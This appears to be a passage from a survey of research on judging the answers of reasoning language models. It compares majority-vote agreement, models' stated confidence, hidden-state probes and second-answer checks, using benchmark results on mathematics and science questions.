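A higher index shows that the remaining errors are more alike, but it doesn't necessarily mean that thinking pushes traces towards the same mistake. Suppose four wrong traces return 210, 210, 96 and 84. One pair in six matches, so the index is 0.17. If thinking corrects the traces that returned 96 and 84, only the two 210s remain wrong and the index rises to 1, even though the vote has gained two right answers. Matching the problems does not rule this out, because the errors within those problems can still differ.

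### The vote has fewer problems to decide

Thinking also raises accuracy, which makes agreeing traces more likely to be right. In the formula for two agreeing traces, a rise in C from 0.379 to 0.509 lowers the chance that they are right from 54% to 47% if accuracy p stays at 0.4. If p also rises to 0.6, the chance becomes 82%.

Althoubi measured this second effect by counting the problems on which fewer than half of the traces were right, meaning three or fewer out of eight. The spread of the errors matters mainly on these problems, because when most traces are right, the right answer wins the vote regardless of how the errors are spread. Averaged over the ten combinations of model and benchmark, such problems made up 36.9% of the total with thinking off and 13.6% with thinking on. They include problems that no trace got right, where no spread of errors could help.

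The reduction varied widely by subject. The share of questions on which most traces are wrong fell by a factor of between 3.4 and 6.5 on the three mathematics benchmarks, but by a factor of only 1.4 on GPQA-Diamond, from 47.0% to 33.9% for the 8B model. Most of a thinking model's traces are therefore still wrong on a third of the science questions, and its errors also coincide most on those questions.

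Althoubi checked whether the concentration hurts the vote by looking at problems with at least one right trace but fewer than half. Voting still gave the right answer on 6.7% of them for the 8B model with thinking on and 13.0% with it off. For the 32B model, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. The lower rates with thinking on fit the theory, but so few problems qualify that the difference could be chance, and Althoubi presents it only as supporting evidence.

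Comparing accuracy gains looks like a simpler test, but it gives the wrong impression. On MATH-500, going from one trace to eight raised the 8B model's accuracy from 94.8% to 96.4% with thinking on, and from 84.4% to 89.4% with it off. Voting seems to help three times as much without thinking. But a model at 94.8% can gain at most 5.2 points, while a model at 84.4% can gain 15.6. Dividing each gain by this headroom gives

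(accuracy with 8 traces − accuracy with 1) / (1 − accuracy with 1)

which is 0.31 with thinking and 0.32 without. Across the four reasoning and four non-reasoning models in the study, the averages are 0.250 and 0.249. The apparent threefold advantage was a difference in starting accuracy, and Althoubi says that an earlier version of the paper made this mistake.

On the other four benchmarks, the reasoning models captured more of the headroom (0.163 compared with 0.091). The corrected measure is still an imperfect test of how well voting works, because it treats every remaining error as equally fixable, when the last 5% of errors on a benchmark may be much harder to fix than the first 5%.

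The vote share was a slightly worse confidence score with thinking on. For the 8B model, its AUROC on benchmarks other than MATH-500 fell from 0.869 without thinking to 0.805 with it. The drop was almost the same for the 32B model, though the differences on individual benchmarks are too uncertain to interpret.

### When voting lowers accuracy on most problems

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 traces for each of the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond from two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting lowered per-problem accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

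Bahuguna estimated per-problem accuracy, the probability of answering a given question correctly, for a single trace and for a 64-trace vote. A question counted as a *backfire* if the vote's accuracy was lower. If 20% of the traces are right and 50% agree on one wrong answer, a single trace has a 20% chance of being right and the vote has almost none. This counts as a backfire even though single traces usually get the question wrong too.

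Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Voting can raise overall accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. Suppose that 20%, 20% and 50% of the traces are right on three questions, and that the right answer is the most common one only on the third. Compared with a single trace, a large vote lowers accuracy from 20% to 0% on each of the first two questions but raises it from 50% to 100% on the third, so average accuracy rises from 30% to 33%.

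With four options, voting can also gain more on a question than it can lose. If the right answer isn't the most common one, at most half of the traces can be right, so voting can lose no more than about 50 points. If the right answer leads with just over 25% of the traces, voting can gain almost 75 points. Bahuguna's largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

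The backfire rate is therefore of little use in deciding whether to vote on a whole set of questions, since that depends on overall accuracy. It matters more to a user who has one hard question and assumes that more traces can only help.

Llama's rate of 65.7% is roughly what one would expect from a model that does little better than guess. If a model's most common answer had nothing to do with the right one, it would be wrong on about three-quarters of the questions, and voting would backfire on nearly all of those. Llama's single-trace accuracy is 27.3%, close to blind guessing, which is why Bahuguna treats Qwen as the stronger case.

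High agreement did not reliably indicate a wrong answer either. When at least 75% of Qwen's traces agreed, their shared answer was right on 52.5% of the questions. For Llama, the figure was 28.6%, slightly below the 30.4% for questions where fewer than half the traces agreed, though the high-agreement group has only 35 questions.

Bahuguna leaves the cause open. Althoubi suggests that reasoning concentrates the errors, but that can't explain Bahuguna's results, because neither of Bahuguna's models was trained to reason. GPQA's writers aimed for plausible wrong options, which could concentrate errors without a long chain of thought.

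### High agreement on wrong answers

Larger models also agree on wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a study in which 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, which are not reasoning models. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of the largest model's samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the answer was wrong in 48% of those.

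That figure comes from 182 questions, with a 95% interval of 40% to 56%. The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison with recorded versions, but on only 48 questions with 20 samples each. The largest model's samples again agreed more than those of the smaller gpt-4.1-mini (an average share of 0.89 compared with 0.82), but both models were right on 48% of the questions.

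Asking gpt-4.1-mini for a chain of thought lowered the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Ding also tested three Claude models that reason internally, using 48 questions and ten samples each. The error rate at high agreement was 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. These rates are rough because there were so few questions, but they give no reason to assume that high-agreement errors disappear in reasoning models.

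Some of the agreement may come from an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and drew new samples, the vote's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. The intervals for gpt-4.1-mini overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Althoubi argues that a preference for certain positions can't explain the higher collision index, because the weights and the prompt were the same in both modes. This isn't quite conclusive, since the same weights could rely on position more in one mode than in the other.

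Agreement between different models has a similar weakness. Of 15 questions that both gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on ten, about twice as many as Ding estimated would match by chance. Some of these matches may reflect errors in the answer key, since Ding found a minority of GPQA questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

In the extreme case, every sample makes the same error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples per question and called an error *self-consistent* if all of them gave the same wrong answer. They tested *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. Its AUROC was 0.88 for errors on which the samples disagreed, but only 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The low value follows almost directly from the definition, because semantic entropy relies on disagreement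 between samples, and there is none when an error is self-consistent.

On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the frequency of these errors stayed level or rose as models grew. Tan and colleagues improved detection with a probe that also reads the hidden states of a second model, but they did not establish what causes the errors.

When a very accurate model is wrong, it may repeat the same wrong answer in most of its traces, which voting can't correct. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested majority voting over five samples on the American law school admission test. On 1,037 questions, voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made no right answers wrong. On the questions GPT-5 got wrong, it usually gave the same answer all five times. For a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, voting corrected 98 answers but made 58 right answers wrong. These are multiple-choice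 questions in logic and reading, so the result may not carry over to mathematics.

### Knowing when a vote has settled

Agreement predicts whether more sampling will change the winning answer more reliably than it predicts whether that answer is right. Bahuguna tested a rule that stops after eight traces if at least 75% of them agree and otherwise continues to 64. For Qwen, the rule used 63% of the traces and reached 36.8% accuracy, compared with 36.9% for the full vote. A similar rule in Ding's data used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors. Both rules save computation by stopping once the vote has settled, but a vote can settle on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one.

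Agreement works better as a confidence signal on open-ended mathematics such as AIME, where there are a thousand possible answers and two unrelated errors rarely coincide. In all six of Ding's model and prompt combinations, the share of agreeing samples correlated more strongly with correctness on AIME than on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-4.1-mini with a chain of thought, the rank correlation was 0.58 on AIME and 0.38 on GPQA-Diamond.

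Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, found a similar pattern in three open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. On 150 recent contest problems, a majority vote over 16 traces was right 78.4% of the time. They then drew eight more traces from the same model and seldom found a different answer with at least five votes. When the original vote was wrong, most often no answer got five votes in the new traces, so a user would have had some warning.

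Even when the traces disagree, the right answer may be missing from all of them. At least one of the 16 traces was right in 87.7% of all cases, but in only 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the traces could have helped. Solving the problem a different way sometimes did. Ma and Zhang had the models write eight programs per problem and replaced the vote only if at least six programs agreed on a different answer. This corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no right ones.

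## How much does a reasoning model's stated confidence tell us?

A model's stated confidence is available after one trace, but majority voting can't measure confidence without at least two, because the vote share of a single trace is always 1.

### Asking for the rating

Del and colleagues compared six ways of asking a model how confident it is in its answer. In three of them, the model gives a confidence rating together with its answer. The researchers only request a number, tell the model to check its reasoning first, or tell it to reflect on its certainty while solving the problem. In the other three, the model reads its finished trace in a second pass and then rates the answer. The researchers only request a rating, tell the model to check the steps, or tell it to pay attention to hedging and other signs of doubt.

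On mathematics problems, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 when the model was asked to check the steps in a second pass, 0.73 when it was simply asked for its confidence alongside the answer, and 0.68 when it was asked to look for signs of doubt. Checking the steps gained less than 0.01 over the plain request, which hardly justifies the extra computation of a second pass. The three second-pass prompts used identical traces, but their scores differed by up to 0.06, so the rating depends on the wording of the request as well as on the trace.

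With several traces, only the ratings of those that gave the majority answer count. Suppose again that five of eight traces return 204, for a vote share of 0.625, and that their ratings are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80. The stated confidence in 204 is the average of these five, 0.90. Del and colleagues also tested a mix of the two:

mix = λ · vote share + (1 − λ) · stated confidence

With their default of λ = 0.5, the mix for 204 is 0.76.

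### From one trace to eight

They ran three open-weight reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Of the 17 tasks, three are in mathematics, eight are in science and related subjects such as economics, and six are in a group labelled humanities, which includes law and business. For each question, they generated ten traces and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

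| AUROC | Stated, 1 trace | Stated, 8 traces | Vote share, 2 | Vote share, 8 | Mix, 2 | Mix, 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.687 | 0.775 | 0.633 | 0.707 | 0.777 | 0.824 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 0.787 | 0.849 | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.855 | 0.887 |
| AIME | 0.664 | 0.817 | 0.826 | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Mathematics average | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
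| GPQA-Diamond | 0.746 | 0.808 | 0.663 | 0.754 | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| Science average | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the confidence rating from a single trace ranks answers about as well as the vote share from eight. Stated confidence also beats vote share on GSM8K and the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions at every number of traces, but vote share is slightly ahead in physics and engineering at eight traces. In law, a single rating is barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.574.

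Vote share wins by a wide margin on AIME, but that result depends on a small number of wrong answers and on the prompt used to elicit confidence. With eight traces, gpt-oss-20b was right on 98.2% of the 60 problems, so its AUROC depends on about one wrong answer. Qwen3 had about eight wrong answers and the DeepSeek model about 15. For the DeepSeek model, which made most of the errors, stated confidence was the better signal (0.952 compared with 0.897). The main experiments used the instruction to reflect on certainty, which ranked fifth of the six in mathematics, and Del and colleagues report that a simpler request substantially improved stated confidence on AIME.

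Elsewhere, vote share is a weaker signal because the traces agree too often. The clearest case is Qwen3 on GSM8K, where vote share across eight traces had an AUROC of only 0.597, while their average confidence rating reached 0.777. Del and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort with the same total number of tokens. Vote share was much weaker at high effort, while stated confidence held up. Part of the drop occurs because longer traces allow fewer votes within the same token budget, but it also fits Althoubi's finding that thinking makes wrong answers coincide more often.

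### Why mixing the two helps

With two traces per problem, the vote share is the same for every problem on which the traces agree, but the model's confidence ratings can still rank those problems. The vote share can separate answers with equally high ratings when the second trace reaches the same answer on one problem and a different answer on another.

Unless the ratings are very far apart, the mix sorts answers by agreement first and by stated confidence second. At λ = 0.5, a disagreement between two traces lowers the score by 0.25, and it takes a difference of 0.5 in stated confidence to make up for that. An answer with two votes and an average rating of 0.80 gets 0.90, while an answer with one vote and a rating of 0.95 gets 0.725. This may be why Del and colleagues got nearly the same AUROC over a wide range of λ, with a drop only close to pure voting or pure stated confidence.

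The rank correlation between the two signals was lowest with few traces and in mathematics, where mixing them helped most. As the number of traces grows, the signals rank the answers more similarly and mixing them helps less.

The headline result is that a mix of the two signals from two traces (0.842 in mathematics) beats either signal alone from eight. Almost all of the mix's lead over stated confidence comes from AIME. The mix scores 0.777 on GSM8K and 0.855 on MMLU-Pro mathematics, compared with 0.775 and 0.849 for stated confidence, and it is slightly behind on GPQA-Diamond. It is safer to conclude that the mix with two traces does about as well as stated confidence alone with eight.

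Results for different numbers of traces are also hard to compare because the answers being judged differ. When two traces disagree, the system returns one of the two answers at random, and a low score for that answer counts in the mix's favor. With eight traces, the vote often corrects the answer instead. Average accuracy in mathematics was 89.6% with two traces and 91.9% with eight, so a user who also wants better answers still has a reason to run more traces.

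### Correctness or commitment?

These results treat the rating as a rough estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that it has more to do with whether the model will commit to the answer. In the experiment, a model answers a question. In a separate request, it sees the question, its answer and, for reasoning models, its trace, and rates its confidence using one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a third request, it decides whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The confidence request doesn't mention this decision.

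Kumaran computed two AUROCs from the same confidence ratings, one for separating right answers from wrong ones and one for separating answers the model committed to from those it withheld. The study tested four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B with thinking on) on four benchmarks, ranging from short factual questions to the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the rating predicted whether the model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with a median AUROC difference of 0.16.

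An analysis of variance gave a similar result. It measured how much of the variation in the ratings was associated with whether the answer was right, and how much with whether the model later committed to it. The median partial η², the share of variation that one factor explains after accounting for the other terms, was 0.25 for commitment and 0.06 for correctness.

Both results have a less interesting explanation. Suppose the rating is purely an estimate of correctness, and the model abstains whenever that estimate falls below a threshold. The rating would then predict the decision perfectly, but it would predict correctness only as well as the model can estimate it.

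To test this, Kumaran used four models that answered without reasoning, for which the calibrated probability of the answer token was the best available predictor of correctness. Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that this probability could explain linearly. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran argues that if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would predict neither.

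That argument has a gap, because if the model bases both its rating and its decision on the same noisy estimate, the noise will also predict the decision. Under either explanation, though, part of the rating varies with the decision and carries no information about correctness.

This test is harder to apply to reasoning models because the answer token's probability is a poor guide after a long trace. In four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compute that probability, the rating separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probability did. For reasoning models, the case therefore depends mainly on the difference in AUROC and the variance analysis.

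Kumaran also trained linear probes on the hidden state of Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, with thinking off. The hidden state was taken just after the model answered a factual multiple-choice question, before any mention of abstaining. The best probe for whether the model would later abstain had an AUROC of 0.94, while the probe for whether its answer was correct levelled off at about 0.66. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in the hidden state. In another experiment, Kumaran isolated the part of the stated-confidence direction that was unrelated to token probability. Shifting the activations towards the low-confidence end of that part made the model abstain more often.

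The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is less surprising given that the decision depends only on the model and the prompt, whereas correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. These probes read short factual answers, so they may not carry over to mathematical reasoning.

The ratings can still be useful for judging answers. Across all of Kumaran's runs, their AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.51 to 0.77. But a high rating is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems when the model is wrong and would commit to the answer anyway.

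### A wrong number in the context

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, make the stronger claim that stated confidence only filters out answers that look implausible. They built arithmetic problems with two to four steps, replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number, for example by adding one or multiplying by ten, and had the model continue from there. The 500 problems gave 1,400 versions, with and without errors. Four of the five model variants, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, worked without extended reasoning, and the fifth was Qwen3-4B in thinking mode.

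A linear probe on the hidden states distinguished contexts with an inserted error from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.985 and 0.997 at its best setting for each model. On types of error it had not seen in training, its AUROC was at least 0.916. When Goel and colleagues asked the models for a confidence score, the ratings took only two values, and answers were wrong about equally often at each. They don't report the error rates, so it is hard to say how close to useless the ratings were.

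Among the problems with an inserted error, the probe did about as well as chance at predicting whether the error would spoil the final answer, which is what matters to a user (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). The probe detects a wrong number in the context, whereas stated confidence is about the answer. Its near-perfect score at detecting inserted errors therefore doesn't show that a probe judges answers better than stated confidence does.

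We can learn little about confidence after a normal reasoning trace from Qwen3-4B with thinking on, because its outputs were very short for a reasoning model and its answers were almost always wrong. The outputs averaged only about 90 tokens. Turning on thinking lowered accuracy on clean problems from 29.1% to 12.8%, and with an inserted error it fell to 1.2%.

### Good order, bad numbers

AUROC doesn't measure overconfidence. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) also measures calibration. Its benchmark has 347,496 traces from six open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The test questions cover mathematics, medicine, finance, law and general reasoning. All the methods in the table except stated confidence are classifiers trained on about 10,000 labelled answers per model, from datasets not in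 the test.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| The probe of Zhang and colleagues | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Statistics of token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Graph network on hidden states | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Text encoder | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Text encoder with chunk structure | 0.670 | 0.148 |

Stated confidence had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) and classified only 14% of the wrong answers as wrong. The highest AUROC came from a text encoder, a separate small language model that takes the written trace as input but not the reasoning model's activations. Adding a layer that represents how the trace divides into chunks gave the lowest ECE.

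Zhang and colleagues' probe did poorly partly because the benchmark used the first chunk score above a threshold, even if the model later changed its answer. All the methods also worked with traces of at most 4,096 tokens, compared with 60,000 in Del and colleagues' experiments. This shorter limit and the weight given to subjects such as law may partly explain why stated confidence ranked answers less well here. Khanmohammadi and colleagues left out majority voting because of the compute it requires.

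Training can make the overconfidence extreme. In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with a reward only for correct answers. The trained model answered 74.4% of the test problems correctly, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.517, a Brier score of 0.255 and an ECE of 0.255. A model that always states 100% confidence gets a Brier score and an ECE equal to its error rate, which here is 0.256, so this model must have stated near certainty almost every time.

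A second version also had a reward for honest ratings. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c for the stated confidence, the reward was

z − (c − z)²

The penalty for a wrong answer is zero at a confidence of 0 and a full point at a confidence of 1. For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. This training cut the ECE to 0.115 and raised the AUROC to 0.625, while accuracy was almost unchanged.

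A separate estimator did far better on the first version's answers, with an AUROC of 0.862 and an ECE of 0.037. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's hidden states hold more information about correctness than its stated confidence does. But their estimator is a second full-size language model, fine-tuned to read the problem and the solution. It may have learned to check the solution, so the result doesn't show that a small probe could find the same information in the original model's activations.

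They also tested four commercial models on the same mathematics problems. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.557 for Gemini 3 Flash with thinking off to 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The ECE ranged from 0.136 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.300 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

A fairly good ranking can coexist with severe overconfidence because a model may use only the top of the scale and still place right answers slightly higher. Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 70 right, but never states a confidence below 0.90:

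| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 50 | 6 | 89% |
| 0.90 | 20 | 24 | 45% |

The ratings have an AUROC of 0.76, about the same as a single rating on GPQA-Diamond in Del and colleagues' results. Their ECE is 0.24, because the average rating is 0.94 and only 70% of the answers are right. A user who accepts every answer rated 0.90 or above accepts all 30 wrong answers. With enough labelled answers, the user could learn to read 0.98 as 0.89 and 0.90 as 0.45, but this only works if the ratings differ. In Kumaran's runs on MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 with thinking off rated more than 98% of its answers at 100. Rescaling can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones within that group.

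## Does a probe on one trace judge answers better than a vote over several?

Few studies score a probe, a vote and stated confidence on the same answers, and their results differ on which is best. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report the largest lead for a probe. They had Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model, solve MATH-500 problems step by step. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of each solution, using 100 problems, and tested it on another 200.

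| Signal | AUROC | Extra cost per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | 0.953 | one pass over the solution |
| Vote share, 5 traces | 0.823 | five generations |
| P(True) | 0.721 | one short request |
| CCS | 0.718 | one pass over the solution |
| Probability of the written solution | 0.676 | none |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 | one short request |

CCS, Burns and colleagues' probe trained without labels, uses the same hidden states but scored well below the vote, so the supervised probe's lead depends on its labels. Stated confidence did worst because the model reported high confidence in nearly every answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, its ratings averaged 4.87 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones.

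### How solid is the probe's lead?

The probe's 0.953 comes from cross-validation on the training problems, and it did just as well on the 200 test problems (0.956). Its score varies more with the choice of model. Yuan and colleagues give test scores for four other models, and the probe did worse on all of them: 0.724 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.737 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.811 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.852 for a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, the only reasoning model in the study. They compare the probe with a vote only on Qwen2.5-3B. If a five-trace vote scored 0.823 on the other models too, it would beat the probe on three of the four.

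Even for Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the last token of the full trace had an AUROC of only 0.800 on 89 problems in the paper's experiment on where in the solution the signal appears. The difference between 0.800 and 0.956 is larger than the probe's lead over the vote, and Yuan and colleagues don't explain it.

The token limit could also have helped the probe. Solutions were limited to 512 tokens in some experiments and 1,024 in others. A solution that runs into the limit has no final answer and counts as wrong. A probe on the last token can easily detect that a solution is unfinished without using any information about whether the mathematics is correct.

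The accuracies suggest that this, or some other formatting problem, affected the results. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 65% for the 14B version and 53% for the 3B version. It also had the highest cross-validated probe score of all nine models, 0.977. Yuan and colleagues take that score as a sign that large models represent their errors more linearly, but this doesn't explain why the largest model solved so few problems. Counting the unfinished solutions would show how much of the signal comes from the limit.

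The limit also makes the R1-Distill result hard to apply to normal reasoning traces. In Althoubi's runs, Qwen3-8B averaged 5,251 tokens per MATH-500 problem with thinking on.

### The same probe loses when it has to choose

Yuan and colleagues then used the probe for best-of-N selection. The table gives the accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Traces | Random trace | Best probe score | Majority vote | Oracle |
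| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 59% | 58% | 63% | 73% |
| 8 | 60% | 63% | 67% | 84% |
| 12 | 56% | 62% | 75% | 88% |

With 12 traces, the probe's choice was right on 62% of the problems and the majority vote was right on 75%. At least one trace was right on 88%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was right on 70%, slightly less than picking a trace at random (72%), and the vote was right on 75%.

The probe therefore seemed far better than the vote at judging answers but was much worse at choosing among them. It may have chosen poorly partly because Yuan and colleagues trained it on traces generated without sampling randomness and then applied it to sampled ones. Both results could also occur if the probe mostly detects how hard a problem is, a possibility the next section examines.

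### Asking for the answer a second time

Yu and colleagues provide a larger comparison on models that were built to reason. They tested six reasoning models from three families on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME, OlympiadBench (581 olympiad-level problems) and Minerva (272 technical problems that need a calculation). Their method, TrAC, also scores a single trace, but it isn't a correctness probe in the sense used so far because it doesn't read hidden states. It works as follows:

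1. The model writes a trace and gives its answer.
2. A program takes the chain of thought, adds the marker that ends the thinking and the words "The final answer is", and has the model continue for at most 16 tokens.
3. The program checks whether the new answer matches the original one and records four measures of how probable the new answer's tokens were.
4. It adds 27 numbers that summarise the token probabilities in the original trace, such as their averages in eight successive parts and the share of very improbable tokens.
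5. A logistic regression turns these 32 numbers into a probability that the original answer is right.

Suppose the chain of thought arrives at 204, but the model then gives 210 as its answer. The second request will probably return 204, and the mismatch is a warning that 210 may be wrong. The two answers matched for 87.6% of the right traces and 24.7% of the wrong ones. In about 78% of traces, the chain of thought already contained the final answer, so the second request often repeats it. TrAC did somewhat worse on traces that didn't contain the answer, with an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.912 on those that did.

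The method beat an eight-trace vote only when its two parts were combined. Together, the second answer and the summary of the trace had an average AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.878 for vote share. Alone, the second answer reached 0.834 and the summary 0.789.

| AUROC | TrAC, 1 trace | Vote share, 8 traces | Both, 8 traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.896 | 0.849 | 0.902 |
| MATH-500 | 0.931 | 0.937 | 0.962 |
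| Minerva | 0.760 | 0.764 | 0.794 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.940 | 0.914 | 0.954 |
| AIME | 0.944 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.878 | 0.916 |

TrAC's average lead is 0.016, with a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.022. Voting is slightly ahead on MATH-500 and Minerva. The MATH-500 result is due mainly to Phi-4-reasoning, for which vote share scored 0.974 and TrAC 0.875. TrAC was better for four of the other five models.

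TrAC scored higher in 19 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, lower in 10 and the same in one. About three-quarters of its total lead comes from Qwen3.5-9B. Without that model, the average lead shrinks to about 0.005.

Qwen3.5-9B also solved surprisingly few of the problems, 58% of MATH-500 and 10% of AIME, while the older and smaller Qwen3-4B solved 77% and 42%. Qwen3-8B solved 79% of MATH-500, compared with about 96% in Althoubi's runs, where its traces were longer. Many of the traces that Yu and colleagues scored may therefore have run out of tokens before giving an answer, as may some of Yuan and colleagues' traces. TrAC would flag such traces easily, because a missing answer can't match the one from the second request.

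The scores also vary within the paper. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, TrAC had an AUROC of 0.968 in the main results but 0.803 in another test that used the same default settings on about 295 of the problems. On Minerva, the second score was higher, at 0.804 compared with 0.745. Yu and colleagues don't explain these differences, and the MATH-500 difference is ten times TrAC's average lead over the vote. The results are stronger evidence that one trace can do about as well as eight than that TrAC ranks answers better than the vote.

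Unlike vote share, TrAC learns from labelled answers, which could make the comparison unfair. Yu and colleagues checked this by training a logistic regression on the same labels, using several vote statistics and token probabilities from the eight traces as inputs. The regression reached 0.871, slightly less than plain vote share, so labels alone didn't improve the vote.

### What the extra traces cost

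On Qwen3-8B, the second request added 2% to the time needed for one trace, assuming the server keeps its computations for the trace in memory, and 16% otherwise. Generating eight traces for a vote took only 2.39 times as long as generating one, because a graphics processor can generate them in parallel, but it used about eight times as many tokens.

| Method | Time relative to one trace | Average AUROC |
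| --- | --- | --- |
| TrAC, 1 trace | 1.02 | 0.894 |
| Vote share, 2 traces | 1.18 | 0.765 |
| Vote share, 4 traces | 1.58 | 0.855 |
| Vote share, 8 traces | 2.39 | 0.878 |
| TrAC and vote, 8 traces | 2.41 | 0.916 |

Voting adds more delay when traces are longer. Eight traces took 1.7 times as long as one on MATH-500 and 3.0 times as long on OlympiadBench. TrAC works without hidden states, but it needs token probabilities and a way to make the model continue from a finished chain of thought, which many commercial interfaces don't allow.

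### When all eight traces agree

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, all eight traces agreed on 7,485 of about 13,000 answers, and 243 of those (about 3%) were wrong. Vote share can't rank these answers because they all tie, but the second-answer half of TrAC had an AUROC of 0.839.

This helps explain why adding TrAC to an eight-trace vote raises the average AUROC from 0.878 to 0.916. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.022 to 0.055, and outside AIME the combination beat the vote alone in 21 of 24 cases. Adding stated confidence had a similar effect in Del and colleagues' results.

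The unanimous errors are only about 6% of the wrong answers in these experiments, judging by the models' accuracies. Most wrong answers come with some disagreement that a vote can detect. But unanimous answers are the ones a user is most likely to accept without checking, so catching even a few errors among them is valuable.

### On science questions, the vote is ahead

Yu and colleagues also tested three of the models on GPQA-Diamond. They report the result for the second answer but not for full TrAC.

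| AUROC on GPQA-Diamond | Second answer, 1 trace | Vote share, 8 traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.768 | 0.796 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning | 0.589 | 0.753 |

The vote scores higher for all three models. The second answer alone trailed the vote by an average of 0.10 here, compared with 0.04 in mathematics. Each model got between 83 and 97 questions wrong, so these scores are more precise than those on AIME.

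The multiple-choice format is a likely cause. If a model ends its chain of thought by guessing option C, it will probably choose C again when asked to finish the same chain of thought. The model may guess differently in other traces, so a vote across them can reveal that C was a guess.

Hidden-state probes also seem to be weaker on science questions, although the evidence comes from chat models. Yuan and colleagues trained probes on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. On new questions from the set, the probes' AUROC was 0.54 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.69 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.956 and 0.737 in mathematics. They don't report majority-voting results for these questions.

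On science questions, a single trace isn't always worse than a vote. In Del and colleagues' results on GPQA-Diamond, one confidence rating did about as well as the vote share of eight traces. Sampling a second answer may be a poor check on these questions because it tests whether the model repeats itself, while a rating can also reflect how sure the model was when it first picked the option.

### Vote share against six signals combined

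Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 with thinking on and off also included two sizes of another reasoning model, Olmo-3-Think. Althoubi scored twelve confidence signals on the same traces as the vote. One of them, called a "last-token probe", may not be a hidden-state probe, because Althoubi describes all twelve as computed from the model's own output and never says that this one reads activations.

The paper doesn't report the probe's AUROC for each model, only its change between MATH-500 and the other four benchmarks. A positive number means a loss in AUROC.

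| Loss of AUROC outside MATH-500 | Vote share | Last-token probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.122 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.113 | 0.042 |
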